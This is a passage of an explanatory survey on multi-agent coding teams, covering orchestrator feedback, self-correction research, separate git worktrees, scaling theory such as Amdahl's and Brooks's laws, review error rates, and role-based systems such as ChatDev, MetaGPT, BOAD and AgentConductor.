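The ledger worker reports that both functions are finished and that all its tests pass. Those tests cover the dinner for three and several amounts that divide evenly. The report is accurate, but the code has a bug. It adds one cent to the first person's share whenever a division leaves a remainder, which is correct only if the remainder is exactly one cent.

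The orchestrator runs the contract test, which first fails when three people split 2 cents. The orchestrator could simply tell the worker that a test failed, but it has the information to be more precise:

```
Failed:    contract test "shares add up to the amount"
Input:     shares(2, ["Ana", "Ben", "Cy"])
Expected:  Ana 1, Ben 1, Cy 0 (total 2)
Actual:    Ana 1, Ben 0, Cy 0 (total 1)
Pattern:   every failing case leaves a remainder of 2 or more
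Keep:      the function's inputs and the order of leftover cents
```

The pattern leads almost directly to the fault. The worker changes the code so that a remainder of r adds a cent to each of the first r shares. The orchestrator then reruns the whole contract test, because a fix can break a case that used to work.

*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) produces feedback of this kind automatically. A planner lists the required changes, an editor makes them, and a verifier runs the tests. The three always work in this order, so there is no orchestrator that decides what to do next. When a test fails, ordinary program code sorts the error into one of 14 types and writes a short report with the expected value, the actual value and a suggested repair. The editor then tries again, within a limit of three rounds.

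Tarshish and colleagues tested SAFEdit on 445 small edits to existing code, using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. SAFEdit succeeded on 51.2% of the tasks at the first attempt and on 68.6% after feedback. A single agent with the same model, tests and number of rounds reached 60.0%. Feedback clearly helped, but the 8.6-point lead over the single agent might come from the separate planner or from the tidy error reports. They did not test SAFEdit with raw error logs, so the cause remains uncertain.

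The same tests supplied the feedback and decided the score, so SAFEdit's 68.6% measures how often it could pass tests whose results it had already seen. Tarshish and colleagues also report that SAFEdit beat Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 64.8%, but the comparison is unfair because Claude Sonnet 4 had one attempt and no feedback.

### What each kind of feedback tells a worker

A failing test gives the worker an input, the correct result and often the line where the program stopped, but no information about untested inputs.

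A reference program, a working copy of the program the team has to rebuild, can supply the correct result for any input. If the bill splitter were such a rebuild, the orchestrator could give both programs the same expense file and compare the payments they print. The comparison would also settle questions the specification leaves open, such as what to do when a name appears twice. But a difference in the output does not identify the faulty module, so somebody still has to trace the difference to its source.

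Reading the changed code can reveal problems that no test covers, such as a duplicated function or a missing requirement. This matters even when the automatic check is extremely strict. In Lu and colleagues' project, the workers proved a theorem under an extra assumption that made it easier, and the Lean proof checker accepted the proof because it was correct. But the theorem was narrower than the one the team wanted, and the workers had already built many later results on it. The team found such problems by comparing its statements with the original papers. A human supervisor, helped by reviewing agents, led six rounds of review, each of which found 10 to 30 issues.

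Another model's general opinion of the code is usually the least informative kind of feedback, because a word like "robust" or "fragile" gives the worker nothing to check. A reviewer can avoid this by naming a line and the requirement it breaks.

Experiments on code repair only partly support this ranking. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2024 one chance to repair faulty Python code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 66.6% of the programs when given the test results, 62.5% when given only a request to fix the code, and 56.0% when given comments written by a smaller model. In a smaller experiment with Java, repair rates with test results and with only the request did not differ significantly.

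*FeedbackEval* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the Python tasks, ranks the types of feedback differently. Comments from a model acting as an expert led to repairs in 62.9% of cases, test results in 57.9%, and mixed feedback in 63.6%. A good written diagnosis may therefore be as useful as a test result, and an orchestrator that can send both has little reason to choose between them.

All the programs in these experiments were faulty, so even the bare request correctly indicated to the model that there was a fault. A reviewer in a real team would have to work out for itself whether there was one.

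### Criticism without an outside signal

In 2023, language models were poor at judging whether their own answers were correct. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without outside help in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. When the researchers used the true answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could correct some wrong answers, but it could not tell which answers needed correcting, so it also spoiled some that were right.

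Adding more critics did not solve the problem. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine answers in total, reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models could repair a mistake when given its location, which is a further argument for precise feedback.

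Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models review their own answers without outside feedback. Reviewing helped most on logic puzzles in which a model has to find values that satisfy a list of conditions. Answers to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, and the review removed about two thirds of the errors. It changed at most 2.1% of the answers on these puzzles from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on harder questions of reasoning and knowledge.

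The strongest models in the study, two versions of Gemini Pro, usually gained little, perhaps because they already check their work while they reason. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Li that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. Stav and colleagues did not test programming, but their results suggest that a reviewing agent will do better with a list of conditions to check, such as "every amount is in cents", than with a general question about quality. Unlike the models in these studies, a coding agent that suspects a fault can also write and run a test, which gives it an outside signal.

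### Separate copies and merging

If all the workers edit the same folder, one worker's half-finished change can make another worker's tests fail. Geng and Neubig avoid this with git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Each worker gets a git worktree, a separate working copy of the project, and must test its code there before submitting it. The orchestrator then merges the submission into the main copy. If a worker stops without submitting anything, the orchestrator looks through that worker's copy and merges whatever is usable.

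Two workers may still change the same lines in incompatible ways, which causes a merge conflict. The worker whose submission caused the conflict then has to fetch the latest main copy, resolve the conflict and submit again. That worker has the most context on its own change but may lack context on the other one. The software company Cursor has instead used a neutral merge agent.

Geng and Neubig also ran teams that shared one folder, to see whether separate copies were necessary. The orchestrator gave these workers different files and warned them not to interfere with one another. The table shows the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents write the missing code of 16 Python libraries and can run the tests. In PaperBench, they write code that reproduces a research paper, and a judge model grades the code.

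| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1% | 57.2% |
| Team sharing one folder | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| Team with separate copies | 59.1% | 63.3% |

On PaperBench, the team that shared a folder did worse than a single agent. A warning not to interfere with one another was probably harder to follow there, because a research paper, unlike the libraries in Commit0, doesn't come with a file structure that shows where to divide the work.

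Git compares text, so it can't detect two changes that contradict each other in meaning. This problem soon occurs in the bill splitter. In its handoff report, the parser worker mentions that a sample expense file records a hotel deposit refund as a negative amount, but the interface in `model.py` requires amounts to be above zero. The orchestrator decides to allow refunds and changes the rule to "in cents, not zero; negative for a refund".

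This change affects two workers. The parser has to accept negative amounts, but the ledger worker, relying on the old rule, has added a line that stops the program if an amount is zero or less. The parser and the ledger are in different files, so git would merge them without reporting a conflict. If only the parser worker learned of the change, the finished program would crash at the first refund.

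The orchestrator therefore sends both workers the old rule, the new rule and an example. In the example, Ana, Ben and Cy share a refund of 200 cents, and their shares are −66, −67 and −67. The ledger's arithmetic already gives this result, because whole-number division in Python rounds down and −200 = 3 × (−67) + 1. The ledger worker only has to make the ledger accept negative amounts. The orchestrator adds negative amounts to the contract test and, after the merge, tests the whole program on the sample file. The other two modules stay as they are, because the balances still add up to zero.

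An orchestrator that relies on its own memory may fail to notify an agent. The automatic notices in Xue and colleagues' system avoid this. Cho and colleagues' freshness report could also avoid it for a resumed worker, since the report would list the edited line in `model.py`.

### The gains and their price

When the workers had separate copies, Geng and Neubig's teams scored higher than a single agent on both benchmarks with all three models tested. The teams had two workers on PaperBench and four on Commit0-Lite. The last two columns compare the team's cost and running time with the single agent's.

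| Benchmark and model | One agent | Team | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |
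| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.8 times | 2.5 times |

The largest gain partly reflects a very weak baseline, since MiniMax 2.5 working alone scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, gained about six points on each benchmark. GLM 4.7's gain on Commit0-Lite was not statistically significant. The teams also took longer than the single agent, even though their workers ran in parallel. Geng and Neubig attribute this mainly to merging, which happens one submission at a time and waits for tests.

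It is less clear whether the extra money would have helped a single agent. Geng and Neubig doubled the single agent's step limit from 100 to 200, and its scores barely changed or fell. But with the lower limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped after an average of 67 steps on PaperBench, so on many papers it would not have used the extra steps. A better comparison would be to spend the team's budget on several separate attempts by one agent and keep the best, using tests to choose it where they exist.

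Geng and Neubig tried running one agent first and then the team on PaperBench, counting the better result for each paper. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this scored 66.8%, against 63.3% for the team alone, and cost about 50% more. They conclude that a long task should go to a team from the start, but their figures support this only for tasks that a single agent is likely to fail.

### Checking the work and deciding when to stop

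In Geng and Neubig's main experiments, the orchestrator left testing to the workers and did not review their code in detail. A further experiment compared three sets of instructions on eight of the libraries. Teams passed 60.2% of the tests in an average of 3,689 seconds when the orchestrator reviewed the code in every round, 55.1% in 2,244 seconds when the workers checked their own code, and 54.0% in 1,909 seconds when the instructions prioritised speed. Compared with self-checking, review seems to have raised the pass rate by about five percentage points and taken 64% more time, although eight libraries are too few to be sure.

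Their system stops when it has merged every part or reached a limit on rounds or steps. It needs a limit because a worker and a reviewer may never agree. Lu and colleagues similarly stop each cycle of review and repair after five rounds. But stopping at a limit can leave important work undone. In one run on the library minitorch, Geng and Neubig's orchestrator kept several workers busy but never assigned `autodiff.py`, which much of the library depends on. The result passed 8.7% of the tests, compared with 34.3% in another run where the orchestrator did assign that file.

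Testing the whole library after each merge could have revealed the problem, because many failures would have led back to the same missing file. The orchestrator could then have moved that file to the front of the queue. Counting merged parts would not have revealed the problem. Likewise, no agent's report should be enough to declare the bill splitter finished. The harness can itself run the contract tests and the sample expense file on the main copy, and let the orchestrator stop only if they pass.

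## What theory predicts about splitting software work

Geng and Neubig's teams scored higher than a single agent but cost more and took longer. Several theoretical arguments help explain when dividing the work should be worthwhile. Most of them predate language models and concern computer processors or human programmers, so they only partly apply to coding agents.

### Parallel work and the best team size

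Amdahl's law limits how much faster a job can get when several processors share it. Amdahl made the argument in 1967, and others later turned it into a formula, according to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020). Suppose one agent needs 1 unit of time for a job, and a share s of the job, such as planning the interfaces, can't be divided. If n agents split the rest equally, the job takes s + (1 − s)/n. With s = 0.3, no number of agents could finish the job more than about 3.3 times (1/0.3) as fast as one agent.

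This leaves out the time needed to put the parts together. If the orchestrator spends an extra time c on each worker, writing its work order and then checking and merging its code, the total becomes

T(n) = s + (1 − s)/n + cn

Each additional worker shortens the middle term by less than the previous one did, but always adds c. The best size is where the two effects balance. Setting the derivative, −(1 − s)/n² + c, to zero gives

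n = √((1 − s)/c)

For s = 0.3 and c = 0.01, this is √70, or about 8.4, and the best whole number is 8.

| Workers | Time, with one agent working alone = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.64 |

Eight workers are slightly more than twice as fast as one agent, but four are nearly as fast as eight. The formula also implies that if c is at least (1 − s)/4, which is 0.175 here, no team of any size finishes sooner than one agent.

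*A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) gives almost the same formula for computer processors. Its last term is c(n − 1), which means a single processor has no coordination overhead, but this doesn't change the best number of processors.

The formula assumes the parts are equal, which they rarely are. In the bill splitter, 15 of the 85 minutes can't be divided. Splitting the other 70 equally among four workers would give 15 + 70/4 = 32.5 minutes, but the critical path takes 40 because the settlement module alone takes 25. The orchestrator can also influence s and c. Writing fuller interfaces takes longer at the start, which raises s, but should lower c by making merging easier.

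*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents. Each team had 20 small programming tasks, which the researchers had assigned beforehand. Teams gained the most speed when the tasks were largely independent and almost none when most tasks depended on others. Their speedups were generally below the limit set by Amdahl's law.

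Another objection, from Gustafson, is that people with more processors often take on a bigger job instead of finishing the same one sooner. If the part that can be divided grows with the team, eight workers with s = 0.3 can do 0.3 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.9 times as much work in the same time, ignoring coordination. A team of agents might use the extra capacity to write more tests or features, but this helps only if somebody wants them.

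The answer of eight agents depends entirely on the values chosen for s and c. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) also reports a best team size of about eight, but it measured tokens per agent. Total token use kept rising with team size, so the result supports neither the formula nor the idea that a team of eight uses the fewest tokens.

### Communication among peers and through an orchestrator

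*The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) describes a team in which every part of the work has to be coordinated separately with every other part. With n people, that makes n(n − 1)/2 links, or 28 for eight people and 190 for twenty. If all communication goes through an orchestrator, n workers need only n links.

Suppose each of eight peers spends 0.01 units of time on each of its seven links. If they all communicate at once, the project is delayed by only 0.07 units, but the team spends 8 × 0.07 = 0.56 units of agent time on communication. An orchestrator that spends 0.01 units on each of eight workers uses 0.08 in total. The two teams may finish at about the same time, but the peers cost much more to run.

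Brooks also counted the time needed to train newcomers. He described a job planned for three people over four months, in which the first month's work takes two months. The manager adds two people, an experienced member spends a month training them, and the team has to redivide the work into five parts. The project finishes as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later, although he called this an outrageous oversimplification. Training should delay agents much less, because a new agent can read the relevant files in minutes, but redividing half-finished work is still a problem.

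An orchestrator reduces the number of links between agents but can become a bottleneck. Suppose each worker codes for 30 minutes and then needs four minutes of the orchestrator's attention. Each cycle takes 34 minutes, so the orchestrator can keep up with at most 34/4 = 8.5 workers. With twenty workers, more than half would be waiting at any time. Gunther shows that Amdahl's law describes the worst case of such a queue, in which all the workers need attention at once. Adding orchestrators below the main one would shorten the queue, but each report would then pass through another summary.

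The main objection to Brooks's calculation is that it counts all possible links, although good interfaces make many of them unnecessary and agents don't use them all. In the experiments in *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), each agent messaged only about two to five others. Agents could also communicate through shared files, which one agent writes and all the others can read. Requiring eight agents to use such files cut the text they wrote by about 42% on work that needed many messages, but added overhead when each task followed from the previous one. But when Mieczkowski and colleagues' agents had to choose their own tasks, they exchanged more messages, overwrote one another's files and were typically slower than a single agent.

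### How errors accumulate and what review can do

If a program has twenty parts, each correct with probability 0.98, and errors occur independently, all twenty are correct with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. This compounding of errors matters most under a strict measure such as ProgramBench's main score, where one failed test fails the task.

This calculation alone is not an argument against a team, because a single agent would also have to write all twenty parts. Splitting the work lowers the chance of success only if it introduces further errors, for example at the interfaces. If the parts need 19 interfaces, each correct with probability 0.99, the chance that everything is correct falls to 0.67 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 55%.

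Review can recover much of the loss. The table again covers only the twenty parts, and its figures depend on the workers repairing every error a reviewer finds.

| Review | Each part wrong | All twenty correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 67% |
| One reviewer that finds 80% of errors | 0.4% | 92% |
| The same reviewer and an independent one that also finds 80% | 0.08% | 98% |
| The same reviewer and one that finds a quarter of the errors it missed | 0.3% | 94% |
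| One reviewer with the workers' blind spots, which finds 30% of errors | 1.4% | 75% |

The second reviewer adds six percentage points if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, only two if the reviewers miss mostly the same problems, and nothing if they miss exactly the same ones.

There is good reason to expect separate agents to share blind spots. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared separately written versions of one program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so writing the versions separately doesn't make their failures independent. Hatton later found that several versions could still be more reliable than one.

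Language models' errors overlap in a similar way. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Much of that analysis used multiple-choice tests, where some agreement is due to chance, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to code. Still, a review by a different model isn't necessarily independent.

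Checks that rely on the same file can all miss the same mistakes in it. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly separate checks on satellite data that used the same table of codes, so they could never disagree about what a code meant. A mistake in the bill splitter's `model.py` could get past every reviewer in the same way. A check against the original specification or a reference program would have a better chance of finding it.

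Reviewers also sometimes make correct code worse. If the reviewer that finds 80% of errors also spoils one correct part in a hundred, the chance that all twenty parts are correct drops from 92% to 76%. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives a threshold for when this trade-off does harm. If each round corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a correct one with probability b, accuracy moves towards a/(a + b). Here that is 0.8/0.81, or 98.8%. The review therefore raises accuracy for workers that are correct 98% of the time but lowers it for workers that are correct 99% of the time. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, but a real reviewer would probably find the easy errors first.

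### Smaller contexts and lost information

Separate context windows can help even if the workers run one after another. Suppose a task has twenty parts, and each adds 10,000 tokens to the conversation. A single agent starts the last part with 190,000 tokens of earlier work in its prompt. If separate workers each receive a work order of 3,000 tokens and return a report of 1,000, each worker's conversation reaches about 13,000 tokens. The orchestrator's conversation grows by 20 × 4,000 = 80,000 tokens.

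This argument assumes that models work less well with long prompts, and that the short work orders and reports leave out nothing important.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn the loss of detail in such messages into a general argument for using one agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. A result called the data processing inequality states that

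I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising or rewriting C can't add information about Y. Anyone with C could also produce the same messages and then answer as the team would, so the best possible answer based on C is at least as accurate as the best one based on M.

The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of C. If a long prompt makes some of C hard to use, the inequality no longer favours the single agent, because a team's messages may preserve details the agent would overlook. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that the theory concerns an ideal reader. Real models often improve when they do more computation on the same information, and communication is one way to do that. The theory also assumes no outside feedback. A worker that runs a test learns something that was not in C, although a single agent could have run the same test.

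Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several facts to answer, using three families of models. They gave the single agent and the teams the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and two of the five types of team. In the sequential team, agents solved the question in steps and passed their results on. In the debate team, two agents criticised each other's answers.

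| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams did better only at the lowest limit, which was too small for useful reasoning. The single agent also tended to stop well below the higher limits, so it often matched the teams with fewer thinking tokens.

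To imitate poor use of context, Tran and Kiela damaged the text of the models' reasoning. The single agent still beat the sequential team when 30% of the tokens were replaced at random, but the team was clearly better at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. This second result weakens the argument that teams help by giving each agent a smaller context, because irrelevant material is closer than random words to what fills a long coding conversation.

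The experiments involved no tools or code, and the questions were short compared with a software project. The results are good evidence against using several agents when one can easily fit the whole problem in its context window. They are weaker evidence about a project that fills the window many times over. A single agent on such a project has to compact its conversation into a summary, which loses information, as do the summaries that agents in a team pass to each other.

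### Conway's law

In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway (1968) argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structure. If two parts of a system interact, the groups that designed them must have agreed on an interface, so the links between the parts match links between the groups. In one of Conway's examples, five people wrote a COBOL compiler that ran in five phases, and three people wrote an ALGOL compiler that ran in three.

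Choosing the workers for a team of agents is therefore already a design decision. Suppose a program has six functions, which form 15 pairs. If two workers write three functions each, nine of the pairs are split between workers. If three workers write two each, 12 pairs are split. One worker can easily write two closely linked functions, but two workers need an agreed interface to do the same. An orchestrator that starts several workers too early may therefore never discover a simpler design.

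Conway's evidence is a handful of anecdotes, and he put the word "proof" in quotation marks. Agents should also be able to avoid the problem more easily than people can, because an orchestrator can design the program first, create workers to match, and replace them when the design changes. Conway recommended organising a team around its need to communicate and keeping it flexible. *When Agents Coordinate* suggests that the work also shapes how a team communicates, because the communication structure its teams built depended on the work. Naming one agent as leader in the prompt did not create a structure by itself. However, that agent was a leader in name only, and an orchestrator that assigns files and controls merging has much more influence over the design.

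### Predictions that experiments can test

- **Team size.** Completion time should fall and then rise as a team grows, and making integration four times as slow should halve the best size. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) instead proposes a formula in which extra agents never slow the team down but bring ever smaller gains. Timing the same project with many team sizes would help to decide between them.
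- **Communication.** The cost of messages should grow faster in a team of peers than in an orchestrated team of the same size. Beyond some size, an orchestrated team's workers should spend more and more time waiting.
- **Review.** A reviewer with new evidence, such as a contract test, should find more of the remaining errors than another copy of the same model that reads the same code.
- **Context.** Splitting should help more as tasks get longer, even if the workers run one at a time. If it helps only when they run in parallel, smaller contexts are not the reason.
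- **Program structure.** Orchestrators told to use different numbers of workers should divide the same program differently. If they all choose the same modules, the work matters more than the team.

A fair test also has to account for the resources each side uses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes crediting a team with a gain only if the single-agent baseline used at least as much of the resource in question, such as tokens or money. If the baseline used no more than the team and did at least as well, that rules out a gain from coordination. Across nine published studies, mostly of reasoning rather than software projects, a team beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons. In 53 of them, the team's lead disappeared when the baseline could combine several answers.

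## Expert roles set by hand, found by search or trained

The calculations in the previous section treat all workers as interchangeable, but many developers give each worker an expert role, and some also try to make the orchestrator better at choosing and directing workers. Researchers first wrote the roles by hand, then had algorithms search for useful ones, and by 2026 were training models to lead teams.

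### Imitating a software company

ChatDev, which Qian and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives its agents titles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. They work through design, coding and testing in a fixed order. At each step two agents talk, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out, until they have a result to pass on. The second agent can ask for missing details before it answers, which is meant to reduce invented code. With GPT-3.5, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's.

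When Qian and colleagues removed ChatDev's features one at a time, removing the role descriptions hurt the results most. They explained that a programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built them, while one without that role wrote command-line programs. In this example, the role supplied a requirement that the user could have put in the request.

MetaGPT, by Hong and colleagues (2023), replaces most of the chat between agents with documents. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect lists the files and interfaces, a project manager divides the work, an engineer writes the code and a quality engineer tests it. The documents go into a shared pool, and each agent takes only the kinds its role needs. With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python functions, while GPT-4 alone solved 67.0%. About four points of the gain came from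 running the code and returning the errors to the engineer.

AgentCoder, which Dong Huang and colleagues published in the same year, has only three roles. A programmer writes the code, and a test designer writes tests without seeing that code. The test executor is an ordinary program that runs the tests and sends any errors back to the programmer. With GPT-4, AgentCoder solved 96.3% of the HumanEval problems. The tests were more accurate when a separate agent wrote them than when one agent wrote both the code and the tests in the same conversation, probably because an agent that has made a mistake in the code is likely to repeat it in the tests.

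These results are now out of date. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Jiawei Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on HumanEval with a plain prompt and no feedback. It solved 89.1%, more than MetaGPT had with GPT-4. HumanEval was also an odd test for a simulated company, because its problems are single functions that leave an architect almost nothing to design. Coding agents now write and run tests themselves as they work, and orchestrators now choose their workers after seeing the task. Researchers who later studied recorded runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT also found many failures.

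### One agent playing every role

If all the workers run on the same model, a single agent could follow their instructions one after another. Jiawei Xu and colleagues tested this with workflows, programs that determine which role acts next and what it receives. They used two systems that search for good workflows automatically, the existing AFlow and their own OneFlow, which favours fewer roles with longer instructions.

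In the usual version, each role is a separate call to the model. In the single-agent version, the harness adds each role's instructions in turn to the end of one continuous conversation. The table shows scores and costs with GPT-4o mini. MBPP is another set of short Python tasks, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents.

| Arrangement | HumanEval | MBPP | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
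| Plain prompt | 89.1% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| AFlow, separate agents | 90.1%, $0.20 | 78.8%, $0.39 | 72.1%, $1.44 |
| AFlow, one agent | 91.1%, $0.20 | 78.8%, $0.28 | 68.4%, $0.53 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 91.6%, $0.03 | 81.1%, $0.07 | 73.5%, $0.28 |
| OneFlow, one agent | 92.1%, $0.02 | 81.4%, $0.06 | 73.5%, $0.28 |

On MBPP the workflows raised the score by six to nine points, so the sequence of steps helped. Giving the steps to separate agents added nothing on either programming test, but AFlow lost almost four points on HotpotQA when one agent played all its roles.

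The savings come from caching. A model that has processed a text can store its intermediate results and reuse them if the next prompt starts with the same text. Suppose five roles each add 1,000 tokens and each has to process everything written so far. The model processes 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 tokens without a cache, but only the 5,000 new ones in a single conversation with a cache. The single agent's dollar figures are estimates that assume ideal caching. The researchers could measure the effect on a smaller open model, Qwen-3 8B. The single agent scored slightly higher there with both workflows, but its running time hardly changed.

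Jiawei Xu and colleagues also prove that one agent can exactly reproduce such a workflow if every role would see the same conversation and use the same model with the same settings, because the answers must then follow the same distribution. However, the workers in an orchestrated team usually don't share one conversation. The proof and the experiments are therefore good evidence that role names add little on short tasks, but they don't show what happens when a project is too long for one context window.

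Running the workers on different models, which might make their roles matter more, did not improve results in a small pilot. AFlow designed a workflow that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it solved 87.0% of HumanEval problems. AFlow's workflows that used only one of the two models solved 90.1% and 90.8%.

### BOAD: searching for useful workers

People may be poor at guessing which roles suit a language model. *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to search for better ones. It treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a limited number of trials must be divided between candidate workers that have done well and those still largely untried, much as a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown odds.

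A candidate consists of a prompt and a description of what the worker needs and returns. One might locate the code behind a fault, for example. All candidates run on the same open model, with 36 billion parameters, and have the same tools. The search starts with a small archive of candidates and repeats four steps:

1. With probability θ/(θ + N), Claude 4 writes a new candidate, where N is the number already in the archive and θ is a constant. New candidates therefore become rarer as the archive grows.
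2. The algorithm chooses the three candidates with the highest scores on a formula that combines past performance with uncertainty.
3. A language model writes an orchestrator prompt for those three workers, and the team tries to repair faults in real Python projects.
4. A judge model reads the record of each attempt and decides whether each worker helped. A worker's reward is the share of attempts in which it did.

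The formula in the second step is

score = m + √(2 ln t / n)

where m is the worker's average reward, n is how often the algorithm has chosen it and t is the number of the current round. Suppose that in round 10 one worker has an average reward of 0.6 after eight trials, and another has 0.4 after two. Their scores are 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36 and 0.4 + 1.52 = 1.92. The algorithm prefers the second worker despite its lower average, because two trials say little about how good it is.

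The judge is meant to prevent free riding. If every member of a team earned the same reward, a useless worker could rank highly by appearing alongside good ones, and a useful worker could lose credit because of another worker's mistake. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues chose the final two workers by their teams' success rate instead of by the judge's verdicts, the share of faults repaired on SWE-bench Live fell from 20.0% to 15.3%.

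The search ran for 20 rounds on 12 faults and took about 12 hours. The table compares the resulting team of two workers with other arrangements of the same model. SWE-bench Live contains newer faults than SWE-bench Verified, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

| Arrangement | Verified | Live |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 49.8% | 12.3% |
| One agent with an optimised prompt | not reported | 16.3% |
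| Team with hand-written workers | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Team found by evolutionary search | 46.0% | 17.0% |
| Team found by BOAD | 53.2% | 20.0% |

Hand-written roles lowered the score on Verified, which supports the suspicion that human job titles are a poor guide to agent roles. But a better prompt for the single agent accounts for about half of BOAD's gain on Live. The remaining difference is 11 faults out of 300, and the prompt search ran for only half as many rounds as BOAD's, so the result is modest evidence that having workers helps.

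The orchestrator also needed a tailored prompt, which named the workers and set out a plan for using them. With a generic prompt that only encouraged it to use the same two workers, the team repaired 16.7% of the faults on Live.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues read attempts in which the team and the single agent had different results. The single agent often changed too much code, or missed one of several places that needed the same repair. The team made shorter changes. When the team failed and the single agent succeeded, the orchestrator had usually accepted a worker's wrong diagnosis without checking it.

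BOAD's team used about as many tokens as the single agent on Verified and 24% fewer on Live. Cho and colleagues measured energy instead and found that, on a newer model, the team used more energy than a single agent.

### AgentConductor: training an orchestrator to write the plan

BOAD sets its team before work starts, whereas *AgentConductor* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator to design a new team for each problem. The problems come from programming competitions, where a solution is usually one short program and depends on finding the right method.

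The orchestrator is a small model with three billion parameters. It estimates how hard the problem is, picks roles from a fixed list and writes a plan in a machine-readable format. The plan states which agents act at each step and which earlier results each of them reads. For example, two agents might propose methods at the same time before a third reads both proposals and writes the code. The system then runs the code, and if it fails, the orchestrator receives the result and writes a second plan.

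Training has two stages. The model first imitates 4,500 example plans, most of them for competition problems. It then learns by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward. For each problem the orchestrator makes eight attempts, and the training compares each attempt's reward R with the others:

A = (R − average of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

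Attempts with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Code that passes all the tests gets a reward of 1.5, code that gives a wrong answer gets 1.0 and code that doesn't compile gets 0.6. Invalid plans get a penalty of between 0.5 and 2.0. Another term rewards plans with fewer agents and connections, and penalises any plan with more than four agents for an easy problem, seven for a medium one or ten for a hard one.

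AgentConductor solved 58.8% of the problems in APPS, a large competition benchmark, while MetaGPT solved 51.3% and GPT-4o mini, answering directly, solved 20.3%. The lead over MetaGPT is 7.5 percentage points, or 14.6% of MetaGPT's score, though the paper reports it as 14.6 percentage points. On two other competition benchmarks, AgentConductor led the next-best system by 1.4 and 1.1 points.

Without reinforcement learning, AgentConductor scored 29.8% on APPS, and 56.5% of its plans were valid. With it, the score rose to 58.8% and all the plans were valid. If every invalid plan failed, the system without reinforcement learning solved about 53% of the problems for which it wrote a valid plan. This estimate is rough, because some invalid plans had merely exceeded the size limit and might still have worked. It still suggests that the small model mostly learned to write plans the system could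 use, and to a lesser extent to choose better teams.

The comparison with GPT-4o mini does little to show whether a team is worthwhile, because the single model answered once without seeing any test results, while AgentConductor could try a second time after a failure.

### Kimi K2.5: training an orchestrator to use parallel workers

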